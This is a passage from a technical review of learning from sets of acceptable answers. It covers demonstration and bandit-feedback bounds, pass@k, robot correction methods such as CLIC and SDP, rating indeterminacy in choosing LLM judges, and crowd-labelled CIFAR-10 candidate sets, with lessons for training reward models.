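A limit on mistakes also limits the error on new questions. Suppose the learner goes through 200 random questions once, and a developer then uses the weights from a randomly chosen point in the run. The expected error is at most (log₂ 1,000) / 200, or about 5%. With exact labels, 199 examples were enough for a 5% error with 95% confidence. The new bound holds only on average, but in both cases the number of examples needed grows as log N divided by the error. For a small class of reward functions and a demonstrator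 who is always right, one correct answer per question is therefore nearly as good as a unique right label.

If the demonstrator makes mistakes, a function that rejects a demonstration may still be the true one, so the algorithm multiplies that function's weight by 1 − γ instead of setting it to zero. It also multiplies by 1 + γ the weights it would otherwise double. Suppose a demonstrator is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, every question has a correct answer, and γ = 0.25. With 1,000 functions, the bound is 1.5 × 50 + (log₂ 1,000) / 0.25, or about 115 mistakes. In general, the number of examples needed to come within e of an imperfect demonstrator grows as 1/e² rather than 1/e.

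These bounds show how much information demonstrations contain, but the algorithm is impractical for training a large model. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^(32,000,000) possible settings. The bound therefore allows 32 million mistakes, and the algorithm would need a separate weight for every setting.

### What a demonstrator can leave out

Besides full-set feedback and demonstrations, Hanneke and colleagues study bandit feedback, in which the learner proposes a label and finds out only whether it is correct. Each input has at most L correct labels, and the learner must later give one correct label for a new input.

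One problem has three labels and two possible cases. In the first, label 1 is correct for every input, along with either label 2 or label 3, depending on the input. In the second, labels 2 and 3 are correct for every input and label 1 never is. A learner with full-set feedback needs one example. If the set contains label 1, it can answer 1 from then on, and otherwise it can answer 2. A learner with bandit feedback only has to test label 1 once.

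Suppose that a demonstrator never shows label 1. If label 1 is correct, the demonstrator shows whichever of labels 2 and 3 is correct for each input, in no predictable pattern. If label 1 is wrong, both of the others are correct, and the demonstrator can show exactly the same sequence. The learner therefore can't tell from the demonstrations which case holds. If label 1 has a two-thirds chance of being correct, each of the three labels has a one-third chance of being wrong on a new input, so the learner's error rate stays at one in three however many demonstrations it sees.

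Joshi and colleagues' bound on mistakes grows with the logarithm of the number of possible functions. It doesn't help here because the pattern of 2s and 3s can be anything, so that number has no limit.

Hanneke and colleagues show that a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when full sets are enough to learn the overlaps of up to L + 1 of its functions. The overlaps matter because a demonstrator may show only labels that several functions have in common. The data then fit all of those functions, so the learner must find labels that satisfy all of them at once.

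Overlaps of more than L + 1 functions add nothing new. If several functions have no correct label in common for some input, then a group of at most L + 1 of them has none in common either. Any one of the functions accepts at most L labels, and for each of those labels, some other function rejects it. The group consists of that first function and one rejecting function for each label. In the three-label example, the overlap of two functions can be any sequence of 2s and 3s, so nobody can predict it for new inputs.

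### The cost of a small error

Even if demonstrations are enough, reaching a low error can take many of them. For a class of fixed complexity with a finite set of labels, Hanneke and colleagues show that about 1/e full sets are enough for an error of e, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their bound for bandit feedback also grows as 1/e, but is multiplied by the number of possible labels. The learner may need about 1/eᴸ demonstrations. For an error of 1%, this means on the order of 100 full sets, compared with 10,000 demonstrations if L = 2 and a million if L = 3.

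A small version of their construction, with L = 2, shows the difference. The inputs are the 10,000 squares of a board with 100 rows and 100 columns. A coin toss gives each square a main label, 1 or 2, which is always correct. The other label is also correct, except in one hidden column, where label 1 is wrong on squares whose main label is 2, and in one hidden row, where label 2 is wrong on squares whose main label is 1. The demonstrator always shows the main label.

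A learner that always answers 1 is wrong only on the squares in the hidden column that have 2 as their main label. There are about 50 of these, so its error is 0.5%. With full-set feedback, any one of these squares reveals the hidden column, because its set contains only label 2. After 600 random examples, there is a 95% chance that the learner has seen at least one. It can then answer 2 in that column and 1 everywhere else, and be wrong on at most one square, where the hidden row and column cross.

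With demonstrations, the learner sees only coin tosses, which contain no information about the hidden column, the hidden row or the squares it hasn't seen. On an unseen square, either label has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The learner can improve only by seeing more squares and repeating their labels. To halve the error, it has to see half the board, which takes about 6,900 random examples. On a board twice as wide and twice as high, the error starts half as large, but halving it takes four times as many examples. The number of demonstrations therefore grows as 1/e².

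The exponent L arises because the learner can compare functions only through the labels they share. In the L = 2 case again, suppose every label is wrong with probability at least v for a function drawn at random from those still plausible. If three such functions are drawn, the first accepts at most two labels. The second rules out one of these with probability at least v, and the third rules out the other with probability at least v, so the three have no label in common with probability at least v². To keep its error below e, the learner has to make such conflicts rarer than about e², which takes about 1/e² demonstrations.

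This is a worst case, and Hanneke and colleagues note that some equally complex classes need only about 1/e demonstrations. It also doesn't contradict the log₂ N bound. There are about 2¹⁰,⁰¹³ ways to fill in the 10,000-square board and place the hidden row and column, so the bound allows roughly 10,000 mistakes.

For free text, L would have to include every acceptable wording of every acceptable answer, so a bound of 1/eᴸ is useless. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that if the number of correct labels has no common limit, no complexity measure of the usual kind can determine which classes are learnable.

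They say they proved the full-set and bandit results for finite label sets themselves and developed the rest with help from Claude and ChatGPT. The examples here are short enough to check by hand, but the general theorems about demonstrations depend on long, recent proofs.

### When people disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that one reward function is right about every question. In the agnostic setting, which drops this assumption, the aim is to do nearly as well as the best function in the class. Hanneke and colleagues show that this can be impossible when learning from demonstrations, even with a single prompt and three responses.

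Suppose one-third of people accept only response 1, and the other two-thirds accept only responses 2 and 3. Each person demonstrates one response they accept, picking at random if they accept two. Each response then appears in one-third of the demonstrations. The split would be the same if response 1 swapped places with response 2 or 3, so we can't tell from the demonstrations which response the fewest people accept.

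The unpopular response is wrong for two-thirds of people, and either of the others is wrong for one-third. Whatever the learner does, there is some response that it gives with a probability of at least 1/3. If that is the unpopular one, the learner's error is at least

1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9

The class in this example has three functions, which accept {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The benchmark counts a function as wrong whenever its set differs from the person's set. The function that accepts {2, 3} is wrong for one-third of people, so the learner's error exceeds the benchmark by at least 1/9, no matter how many demonstrations the learner receives. Hanneke and colleagues adapted this argument from *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), which studies learners that receive questions one at a time.

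If people marked every response they accept, one-third of the sets would be {1} and two-thirds would be {2, 3}, which would show that the learner should avoid response 1. Single answers hide this, just as forced choice hid disagreement between raters in the first section. People often disagree about language-model responses, so this example is closer to reward modelling than the ones in which a single function is always right. It is also the clearest case for collecting sets, because single answers don't show which responses the same person accepts together.

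### Systems that return several answers

Under a measure called pass@k, the learner itself returns k answers and is judged by the best one. Joshi and colleagues extend their algorithm to this case by multiplying weights by k + 1 instead of 2. If the demonstrator is always right, the limit on mistakes falls from log₂ N to the base-(k + 1) logarithm of N. With 1,000 functions, the learner makes at most nine mistakes if it returns one answer, four mistakes if it returns three answers, and three mistakes if it returns nine answers.

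Chakraborty and Ma (2026) show in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that several answers help more when the demonstrator makes mistakes. The number of demonstrations needed to come within e of the demonstrator can grow as 1/e² with one answer, but grows as 1/e with two or more, however poor the demonstrator is.

They explain the change with a question that has two possible answers, only one of which is right. Suppose the demonstrator gives the right answer 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point of that accuracy, a learner that returns a single answer must find out which answer the demonstrator gives slightly more often. That takes about 1,700 demonstrations for 95% confidence, and four times as many if the demonstrator is right only 51% of the time and the learner must come within half a point. A learner that returns both answers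 needs no demonstrations, because one of them must be right.

Returning more than two answers brings a smaller saving. For 1,000 reward functions, an error of 5% and 95% confidence, Chakraborty and Ma's upper bound is about 800 demonstrations with two answers and 400 with eight. The bound assumes the learner has to satisfy a single unknown reward function. If it has to match the demonstrator under every function in the class at once, the 1/e rate remains, but the saving from returning more answers can disappear.

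When a learner returns several answers, someone or something still has to pick the best one. Automated tests can do this for code, and a proof checker can do it for formal proofs, but most free text would need a reward model. In the two-answer example, a reward model trained on the same demonstrations would have to learn whether A or B is right, which is the problem the learner avoided by returning both. Pass@k results therefore don't reduce the amount of data needed to train a reward model.

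### Seeing the whole set after each answer

In *Online Learning with Set-Valued Feedback*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) study a learner that gives one answer per round and then sees all the correct answers. An adversary picks the questions and the sets of correct answers, but at least one function in the class must be right in every round. Raman and colleagues show that the learner may need to randomize its answers.

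In their example, the answers are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and exactly one number is wrong in each round. Each function in the class gives one fixed number in every round. An adversary can predict what a deterministic learner will answer and make that number the wrong one, so the learner makes 1,000 mistakes in 1,000 rounds. Some number is still right throughout, because the adversary has ruled out at most 1,000. A learner that picks at random from 1 to 1,000 in each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the wrong number, so it makes an average of one mistake in total. This difference requires infinitely many possible answers. With four responses on a screen, a deterministic learner can learn anything that a randomised one can.

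Results for different kinds of feedback may make different assumptions, so a problem with more feedback isn't always easier. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) describes classes that are learnable when the learner sees one correct answer per round but not when it sees the whole set. The whole-set version lets a question's correct set change from round to round, while the one-answer version keeps it fixed. If there is only one question, a learner in the one-answer version can therefore repeat the first answer it sees.

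Raman and colleagues also apply their theory to ranking, which is close to what a reward model does with marked responses. The learner ranks a list of items and then sees which ones are relevant. A ranking is correct if it puts every relevant item above every irrelevant one. In the running example, the mark {A, B} makes four of the 24 possible rankings correct: ABCD, ABDC, BACD and BADC. The top-group loss uses the same condition, so marking all four responses or none again teaches the learner nothing.

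We can treat a prompt and its four responses as the question and a ranking of the responses, determined by the reward model's scores, as the answer. If the annotator has judged all four responses, the marks give full-set feedback about rankings, even though they cover far fewer than all the acceptable texts. For a class of reward models with finite complexity in Raman and colleagues' sense, the learner makes more mistakes than the best model in the class, by a number that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. This holds even if no single reward model fits all the annotators.

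Finite complexity is a strict requirement. In ordinary classification, even the class of all cut-offs on a continuous scale fails it when an adversary picks the questions. The result also counts a ranking as wrong if it misplaces a single pair, and it doesn't cover the size of the gaps between scores, which matters in reinforcement learning.

### Between one answer and the full set

How much the mark {A, B} adds to a demonstration depends mostly on whether the learner can assume that unmarked responses are unacceptable. The table compares what a learner learns in the running example when A and B are acceptable and C and D are not.

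| Feedback | Known to be acceptable | Known to be unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | A | None |
| Bandit feedback on C | None | C |
| Marks, blanks may be unread | A, B | None |
| Marks, blanks are rejections | A, B | C, D |
| Full set of acceptable texts | A, B and every other acceptable text | C, D and every other unacceptable text |

If an annotator marks two responses as acceptable but may not have read the unmarked ones, the marks amount to two demonstrations for the same prompt. Joshi and colleagues' bound still holds, because their learner can treat the marks as two rounds with the same question. The second mark may rule out more functions, but it doesn't improve the worst-case bound. In their first example, one function accepts only 0 and the other accepts both 0 and 1. No number of acceptable answers would show that 1 is wrong, but a single example would if the annotator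 saw both answers and rejected 1. In Hanneke and colleagues' three-label example, however, a mark on label 1 is enough, because the demonstrator had left out an acceptable label.

If a blank means the annotator rejected the response, the marks are equivalent to four rounds of bandit feedback on one prompt, with the language model proposing the labels. The theorems on bandit feedback don't apply directly, because Hanneke and colleagues' learners propose labels uniformly at random from a finite list, while a language model mostly writes the kinds of responses to which it already assigns high probability. If it never writes a certain kind of response, the marks can't show whether that kind is acceptable, just as the demonstrator never showed label 1. Showing annotators responses from several models would make such gaps less likely.

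A developer could instead treat the four responses as the complete list of labels. The marks then give the full set of correct labels, and the 1/e rate applies to a learner that picks one acceptable response out of four. The theorem requires at least one correct label for every input, so the developer would have to drop prompts where all four responses are bad or add "none of these" as a fifth label.

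However, picking one acceptable response is much easier than scoring all of them. Hanneke and colleagues illustrate this with a class in which the correct set for each input is either {1, 2} or {1, 3}, in no predictable pattern. A learner that always answers 1 is never wrong and needs no examples, but no amount of training data would let it predict whether 2 or 3 is acceptable for a new input. A reward model has to score whichever response it gets, so the example counts from these theorems are too low for it. Joshi and colleagues similarly note that a learner can't recover the reward function from demonstrations alone, even if they are enough for it to learn to answer well.

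Reinforcement learning can also break an assumption behind the 1/e rates, that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. As the language model trains against the reward model, it produces more of the responses that the reward model scores highly, including any whose scores are too high. These may differ from the responses that annotators marked, so a low error on the original responses doesn't guarantee a low error on the new ones. To measure the new error, a developer would need annotators to mark the updated model's responses.

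## Can a robot learn from corrections read as sets of acceptable actions?

Robotics researchers already train systems on sets of acceptable actions derived from human feedback, although the human doesn't list the actions. A teacher watches a robot and corrects its mistakes, and the learner computes which actions would fit each correction. *Beyond Behavior Cloning* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) calls its method CLIC. All the evidence in this section comes from robot correction, much of it with simulated robots and a program as the teacher.

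CLIC trains a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation. An action is a short list of numbers, such as the speed of a robot's hand in each direction. The teacher can give an absolute correction, which shows the robot what to do, or a relative correction, which gives only a direction, such as "further left".

### From one correction to a set

Suppose an action has two numbers, x and y. The robot chose (0, 0), and the best action is (0.6, 0.4). If the teacher shows an action, CLIC can draw a circle around it:

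circular set = {a : distance(a, shown action) ≤ (1 − ε) · distance(robot's action, shown action)}

The setting ε lies between 0 and 1, and a larger ε gives a smaller circle. If the teacher shows (0.7, 0.3) and ε = 0.5, the radius is 0.38. The best action is 0.14 from the teacher's action, so the circle contains it despite the teacher's small error.

For a relative correction, CLIC imagines a small step from the robot's action in the teacher's direction. It keeps every action that is closer to the end of the step than to the start:

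half-plane = {a : distance(a, end of step) ≤ distance(a, robot's action)}

If the teacher says "right" and the step is 0.2 long, the acceptable actions are those with x ≥ 0.1. CLIC narrows this set by also comparing the step with imagined steps at an angle α from it. In two dimensions, this leaves a wedge that extends α/2 to each side of the teacher's direction. With α = 90°, the wedge contains the best action as long as the teacher's direction is off by no more than 45°.

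The table follows three relative corrections with α = 90°. For simplicity, each wedge starts at the robot's own action, but CLIC usually moves the tip slightly forward.

| Robot's action | Teacher's direction | Actions in the wedge | Overlap of the wedges so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Right | y between −x and x | The whole first wedge |
| (1, 0) | Up and left | x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0 | A triangle with area 0.5 |
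| (0.8, 0.6) | Down and left | x ≤ 0.8 and y ≤ 0.6 | A smaller region with area 0.3 |

The first direction is off by 34°, but the best action stays in the overlap throughout.

Some situations have several best actions. For example, a robot may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and two corrections may then give sets that don't overlap. CLIC's theory joins such sets instead of intersecting them. A later correction on the left can still remove the right-hand route, because the new set overlaps only with the left-hand part. Li and colleagues therefore prove only that the combined set shrinks to some or all of the best actions. The proof requires that the policy keeps trying the remaining actions, that the teacher has some chance of correcting each bad one, and that the combined set always contains a best action.

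In practice, a robot rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. CLIC trains one network on all the sets, without computing these overlaps, and relies on the network to produce similar outputs for similar situations, as in the example of the 100 photographs.

### Training an energy-based policy

An energy-based policy gives every action a number, its energy, and prefers actions with low energy. In situation s, the probability of action a is

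π(a) = exp(−E(s, a)) / Σ exp(−E(s, k)), summed over a sample of actions k

If we write r for −E, this is the softmax from the running example, with actions in place of responses. There are infinitely many actions, so CLIC draws 512 from the current policy. It starts from random actions and moves them towards lower energy with some added randomness. It then computes a target for each one:

target(a) ∝ m(a) · π(a)

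Here m(a) is the probability that a belongs to the set. For a half-plane with a better action a⁺ and a worse action a⁻, it is

m(a) = σ((distance(a, a⁻) − distance(a, a⁺)) / T)

The setting T blurs the boundary. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target and the policy.

If the set has a sharp boundary, m is 1 for actions inside it and 0 for actions outside, and the targets equal PRODEN's weights. CLIC's training step then follows the gradient of the set-level loss. Research in partial-label learning, preference optimisation and robotics has therefore arrived at essentially the same formula.

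Li and colleagues also tried giving every sampled action in the set the same prior weight, which did much worse. This agrees with the image experiments, where PRODEN beat equal weights. The blur also mattered on one task, where T = 0.1 worked well but success fell sharply at T = 0.001 and declined at T = 1.

### Copying the action or comparing two actions

The usual alternative is behaviour cloning, which trains the robot to copy the shown action. Implicit behaviour cloning does this with an energy-based policy, lowering the energy of the shown action and raising the energy of all the other sampled actions, even nearly identical ones. If the teacher's hand shakes, the policy learns each shaky action as a separate target.

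Another method, PVP, uses pairwise comparison. It lowers the energy of the teacher's action and raises the energy of the robot's, but leaves almost every other action unconstrained.

Li and colleagues compared the three methods on a task with one situation, where each action was a pair of numbers and the best action was (0, 0). In each of ten trials, the methods learned from six or seven corrections scattered randomly around the best action. Implicit behaviour cloning put separate energy minima at the individual shown actions. PVP gave high probability to large areas with no data. CLIC's minimum was consistently close to the best action. Shrinking CLIC's circles split its minimum into clusters around the shown actions, as with implicit behaviour cloning.

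This test suits CLIC because the teacher's errors are random, so the circles around them overlap near the centre of those errors. If the teacher always aimed too far to the right, the overlap would be too far to the right as well.

### Success rates

The main experiments used four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a target (Push-T), placing a square nut on a peg (Square), moving a can into a bin (Pick-Can) and lifting an object with two arms (TwoArm-Lift). A scripted expert acted as the teacher. The table gives percentage success rates on Square. It includes a diffusion policy, which normally learns by behaviour cloning and produces an action by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step.

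| Feedback | CLIC, wedge | CLIC, circle | Diffusion policy | Implicit cloning | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action | 93.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 73.2 | 0 |
| Right action plus random noise | 92.5 | 85.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right distance, direction off by 45° | 87.0 | 91.0 | 12.5 | 23.0 | 0 |
| Right direction only | 94.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

When feedback is accurate, reading corrections as sets of acceptable actions has no clear advantage over a diffusion policy that copies the teacher. The advantage on this task is very large with noisy feedback, but it varies. On Push-T with random noise, for example, the diffusion policy succeeded 89.3% of the time and CLIC's wedge version 88.0%.

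Li and colleagues also tested CLIC on a real arm with human teachers. In the Insert-T task, the robot pushes a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. In only ten trials per method from the hardest starting positions, CLIC succeeded in eight, the diffusion policy in three and implicit behaviour cloning in one. CLIC did about as well as before when it was trained offline on the same recorded data as the other two methods, so its advantage doesn't depend on collecting its own corrections during training.

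Two other tasks used a simpler version of CLIC that outputs one best action and trains on comparisons derived from each correction. Comparisons work better in this version because moving that one action moves the whole policy. After 74 minutes of training with relative corrections, the robot caught a swinging ball within two attempts every time and on the first attempt 40% of the time. It succeeded at a pouring task 90% of the time. Neither test included a competing method.

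*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) gives separate evidence that copying corrections can work badly. Across three tasks, a robot that learned to predict and apply human corrections succeeded in 11 of 36 trials. A robot that used the corrections only to decide when and in which directions to adjust, and learned the adjustment itself from a task reward, succeeded in 27. The two robots also differed in which adjustments they could make, but in a better-matched comparison, copying still produced different and much larger adjustments.

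### How much of the set has to be good?

Behaviour cloning assumes that the shown action is right, while CLIC assumes only that the set of acceptable actions read from a correction contains some good ones. This is weaker than the coverage assumption for several correct labels, which requires the set to contain all of them. But CLIC still treats everything outside the set as undesirable, so it lowers the probability of any good action that the set leaves out.

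The weaker assumption is also not quite enough when a learner combines sets. Suppose P and Q are good actions and X is bad. The sets {P, X} and {Q, X} each contain a good action, but they share only X, so a learner would favour X. CLIC can recover because the robot then tries X and the teacher corrects it. If a developer collects the candidate sets only once, before training, the learner gets no such correction.

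The developer controls coverage by choosing the size of the set. On Square with accurate feedback, success fell when α exceeded 120°, because the wedge became too wide to give the robot much information. When the teacher's direction was off by 45°, success fell when α was below 90°, because the wedge could then miss the best action. For the main experiments, Li and colleagues set α to 30° for accurate feedback and 100° for noisy feedback. They could choose these values because they had added the noise themselves. A developer with human teachers would have to estimate how wrong the teachers tend to be.

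*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies a similar idea to demonstrations. It replaces each shown action with a set of actions that the person could have meant to show. Ordinary behaviour cloning is the special case where each set has one member.

### Corrections that go out of date

A relative correction describes an improvement on what the robot did at the time. In the two-number example, the first correction was "right" from (0, 0), so a learner that copies corrections would aim for (0.2, 0). Once the robot has learned to choose (0.6, 0.4), that target is 0.57 away and much worse than the robot's current choice, so training on it again would undo the progress.

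D-COACH, an earlier method for relative corrections, avoids this by keeping only recent corrections, but the policy then overfits to what the robot did recently. A later version keeps the old data and trains a second network to predict how the teacher would correct the robot's current action.

CLIC can keep every correction because the old wedge still contains the improved action. The circular version can't do this with relative corrections. A circle around (0.2, 0) with a radius of 0.1 does not contain (0.6, 0.4), which explains the zero in the last row of the table. Across the four tasks, the wedge version succeeded between 85% and 98% of the time with relative corrections, while the later version of D-COACH succeeded between 12% and 69% of the time.

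### Sets for diffusion policies

*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to diffusion policies that plan sixteen actions at a time. Its method, SDP, draws a circle around each of the teacher's sixteen actions. A diffusion policy can't readily calculate the probability of a given plan, so SDP can't compute CLIC's targets directly. Instead, it generates plans with the current policy and, after each denoising step, replaces any action outside its circle with the teacher's action. It then trains the policy to reproduce the finished plans. Generating them takes about 38% of the training time.

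The table gives average success rates on the same four simulated tasks, in per cent.

| Method | Accurate corrections | Noisy corrections |
|---|---|---|
| SDP | 91.8 | 86.5 |
| Diffusion policy | 87.8 | 71.1 |
| Diffusion policy with an added DPO loss | 69.1 | 62.1 |
| CLIC | 77.2 | 60.6 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 55.9 | 29.3 |

In these tests, the ordinary diffusion policy beats CLIC even with noisy corrections. It reached 68.3% on Square, compared with zero in the earlier experiments. The new tests capped the noise, used camera images and let the diffusion policy plan sixteen actions instead of one, so the earlier zero was partly due to the test conditions as well as to copying. SDP and the diffusion policy share the same network design, so the gap between them is better evidence for reading corrections as sets of acceptable actions.

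On the real Insert-T task, both methods trained on 50 demonstrations and then on 40 episodes with human corrections. SDP succeeded from 35 of 40 hard starting positions and the diffusion policy from 23. This difference is too large to be explained by chance, but the corrections came from people watching SDP's policy, so they targeted SDP's mistakes.

Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the gain partly to information about the robot's bad actions, which ordinary copying does not use. But SDP also beat the diffusion policy on demonstrations that contained no bad actions, where it treated any action within a small, fixed distance of the shown one as acceptable. Some of the gain must therefore come from accepting these nearby actions.

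### What carries over to reward models

An energy-based policy and a reward model have the same form, since both map a situation and a candidate to a number. But CLIC's experiments, like those with MPO, test only whether the chosen output works. A robot that takes one good route succeeds even if the network scores an equally good route very badly, so these results give no reason to prefer the set-level loss for a reward model.

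Other robotics research learns rewards from corrections. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes earlier methods that treat a push on the robot's arm as evidence of what the person values and use it to adjust the weights of a reward function. These methods don't ask the person to name acceptable alternatives.

PVP's zeros probably exaggerate the danger of training reward models on pairwise comparisons. A robot trained with PVP searches all its actions for the lowest energy, so one bad action with an accidentally low energy is enough to make it fail. A language model can similarly exploit a bad response that a reward model accidentally scores highly. But the usual RLHF penalty for diverging from the original model, which PVP lacks, keeps the language model away from most of the responses that no comparison covers.

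CLIC's ability to infer a whole set of acceptable actions from one correction is its main advantage, but also the hardest to transfer to text. It works for robots because an arm movement one millimetre from a good one is usually good too. In text, a small change can turn a good answer into a bad one, as when adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, and two good answers may have hardly a word in common. An annotator who marks both A and B as acceptable has judged B directly, which is better evidence about B than its similarity to A.

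For text, the closest equivalent of correcting a robot's action is editing a response. An annotator's edit gives the developer a worse text and a better one, just as a correction in CLIC provides the robot's action and the teacher's. To build a set of acceptable responses from that pair, the developer would need a measure of distance between texts that puts a real citation far from an invented one, even when both are written in the same style.

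## What do people name when they may choose more than one answer?

In robot correction, the developer decides how wide each set of acceptable actions should be, whereas annotators who mark acceptable responses decide for themselves how many to include. They may mark too few, too many or the wrong ones. No published study seems to have measured how people choose acceptable answers from several language-model responses shown side by side, so the evidence below comes from studies of rating and of image and word classification.

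### From an opinion to a single click

Guerdan and colleagues model how a rater's opinion becomes the rating that a developer records. Their raters judge one response at a time, with options such as "Yes" and "No" for whether it is toxic. The set {Yes, No} means that the rater finds both ratings reasonable. Each set therefore contains ratings of a single response, not several responses.

The model distinguishes the options a rater would endorse when working carefully (the stable set) from the ones they mark (the observed set). The two can differ because of slips of attention. If the interface allows only one mark, the rater then picks one option from the observed set.

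In matrix form, this is

O = F · E · θ

Here θ lists the share of raters with each stable set, E gives the probability that each stable set turns into each observed set, and F gives the probability that each observed set leads to each single pick. The result, O, lists the share of raters who pick each option.

Consider two items. On the second, raters who accept both options choose evenly when they have to pick one, and nobody makes a slip.

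| Share of raters who | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only Yes | 60% | 20% |
| Accept only No | 40% | 0% |
| Accept both | 0% | 80% |
| Pick Yes when forced | 60% | 60% |
| Accept Yes | 60% | 100% |
| Accept No | 40% | 80% |

Forced choice gives the same result whether people disagree (item 1) or mostly find both options reasonable (item 2), as with the two groups of raters in the first section. A developer who blocks an output when at least 70% of raters label it "toxic" would block only item 2 if raters could mark every label they found reasonable, and neither item if they had to pick one.

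Suppose that a quarter of the raters who would accept both options on item 2 stop after marking Yes. Then 40% of raters mark {Yes} and 60% mark {Yes, No}. The share who appear to accept No falls from 80% to 60%, and under forced choice, the share who pick Yes rises from 60% to 70%. Letting raters mark every option they accept removes the effect of having to pick one, but they can still make slips, such as stopping too early.

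To work backwards from picks to sets, a developer needs one more number, which Guerdan and colleagues call β. It is the probability that a rater who picked No would also have accepted Yes. With two options,

share who accept Yes = share who pick Yes + β · share who pick No

On item 1, β is 0 and the result is 60%. On item 2, everyone who picked No would also have accepted Yes, so β is 1 and the result is 100%. Any β between 0 and 1 fits the same picks equally well.

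Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation is to avoid the problem by adding an option for every possible set of answers, such as a "Maybe" that raters must use whenever both Yes and No are reasonable. This is easy with two answers, but four would require sixteen options, which amounts to letting people mark sets.

### Choosing an AI judge

Developers often use a language model as a judge to rate outputs in place of people. They usually pick the judge that agrees best with human forced choices. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the same study, tested this practice on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. In the worst case, the judges selected this way performed 31% worse than judges selected by comparing sets.

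Guerdan and colleagues tested judges on filtering, where a good judge blocks the same outputs as people would, and on estimating how common a property is among a model's outputs. In an earlier version of the experiments, they describe a task on the fluency of summaries where one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least biased judge. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

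This happens because judges differ in how they pick when several options seem reasonable. On the fluency task, the estimated β ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. Two judges that would mark the same options as reasonable can therefore pick differently when forced to choose one, and the judge whose picks happen to match people's looks more accurate.

The study provides much less evidence about people, because the researchers did not collect sets of answers from them. Instead, they used existing forced-choice ratings to calculate what the human sets would be for different values of β, over the range they had estimated for the judges. When people's β was assumed to be below about 0.2, the best forced-choice measure selected judges nearly as good as those selected with sets. The size of the problem therefore depends on how often people find a second option reasonable, which the researchers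 had to assume.

They also propose a repair for developers who already have forced-choice data. About 100 extra ratings, in which people both pick one option and mark the set of options they accept, are enough to estimate F. Judges selected this way were almost as good as those selected with complete sets. However, the repair assumes that β is the same for every item in a task. In the example above, β is 0 for one item and 1 for the other. If the developer pooled them and used the average of 0.5, 80% of raters would appear to accept Yes on both items, and the difference between them would still be hidden. The experiments couldn't reveal this failure because their simulated data also kept β constant within each task.

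### Does marking a set take more effort?

On the study's code page, posted under the user name lguerdan, the researchers say they expect how hard it is to mark a set of acceptable options to depend on the task. With two or three options, marking a set may be easier because raters don't have to agonise over which one to pick. With many options, raters may need longer to consider each one. The researchers say more research is needed.

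It also claims that quickly collected sets are good enough for selecting a judge, because rater errors affect only the human side of the comparison and leave the order of the judges stable. This can't be true for every kind of error. In the example, the slips make it appear that 60% of raters accept No on item 2, so a judge that reports 60% looks better than one that reports the true 80%. Random slips in both directions would do less harm than a shared habit of stopping after the first acceptable option.

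### Ten workers per photograph

The best evidence on the sets of answers people actually choose comes from labels for photographs. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Each task had ten random images, and ten workers did each task. Workers could select more than one of the ten classes for an image. The one-correct reading fits these sets because every image has exactly one right class.

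Workers had to label all ten images, could not use the same label for more than six of them, and could not select more than six labels for one image. Each task cost two cents, with one cent going to the worker and one to the platform.

The workers, who were free to name several candidates, produced 502,190 sets with 712,109 labels in total, or 1.42 labels per set. Since no set is empty, at least 58% contain only one label.

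Wang and colleagues built two datasets, Aggregate and Vaguest, from these sets. Aggregate gives each image every label that any of its ten workers selected. Vaguest uses only the largest set from a single worker.

| Dataset | Labels per image | Images whose set lacks the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 4.87 | 0.13% |
| Vaguest | 3.49 | 17.56% |

The second row casts doubt on the coverage assumption. Even the worker who named the most candidates left out the right one for more than a sixth of the images, although random sets of that size would have missed it about 65% of the time. Workers may name more candidates out of careful doubt or because they click carelessly, and choosing the largest set selects for both.

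Careless clicking could also explain why ten people together named nearly half of all the classes for an average photograph. If some workers clicked at random, choosing 1.42 labels per image, and the rest marked only the right class, three or four random clickers out of ten would be enough to produce the 4.87 labels in the pooled sets. Fewer would be needed if careful workers sometimes added a plausible second label.

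The benchmark also includes nine older datasets with naturally ambiguous labels, such as the faces from *Lost*. In seven of them, the candidate labels always include the right one, and in the other two it is missing from 0.04% and 0.97% of examples. But the candidates come mostly from captions, web tags, sound recordings and lists of possible word classes, so these datasets don't show what annotators leave out when they choose the candidates themselves.

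### What pooling throws away

Pooling ten workers' labels nearly eliminated missing labels but discarded how many workers chose each label. On average, an image received about 14 marks, spread over 4.87 different labels. If nine workers marked "cat" and one marked "dog", the pooled set is {cat, dog}, the same as if five had marked each. The published data contain each worker's set separately, so a learner could use these counts.

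Pooling would cause a further problem for reward models. An extra wrong label does little harm under the one-correct reading, as long as it varies between examples, but the all-correct reading treats every label in the pooled set as correct. Suppose each annotator has an independent 5% chance of accepting a response with an invented source. The chance that at least one of ten annotators accepts it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer who pooled the marks would often train the reward model to score such a response highly, whereas the counts would show that most annotators rejected it or left it blank.

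### How the learning methods ranked

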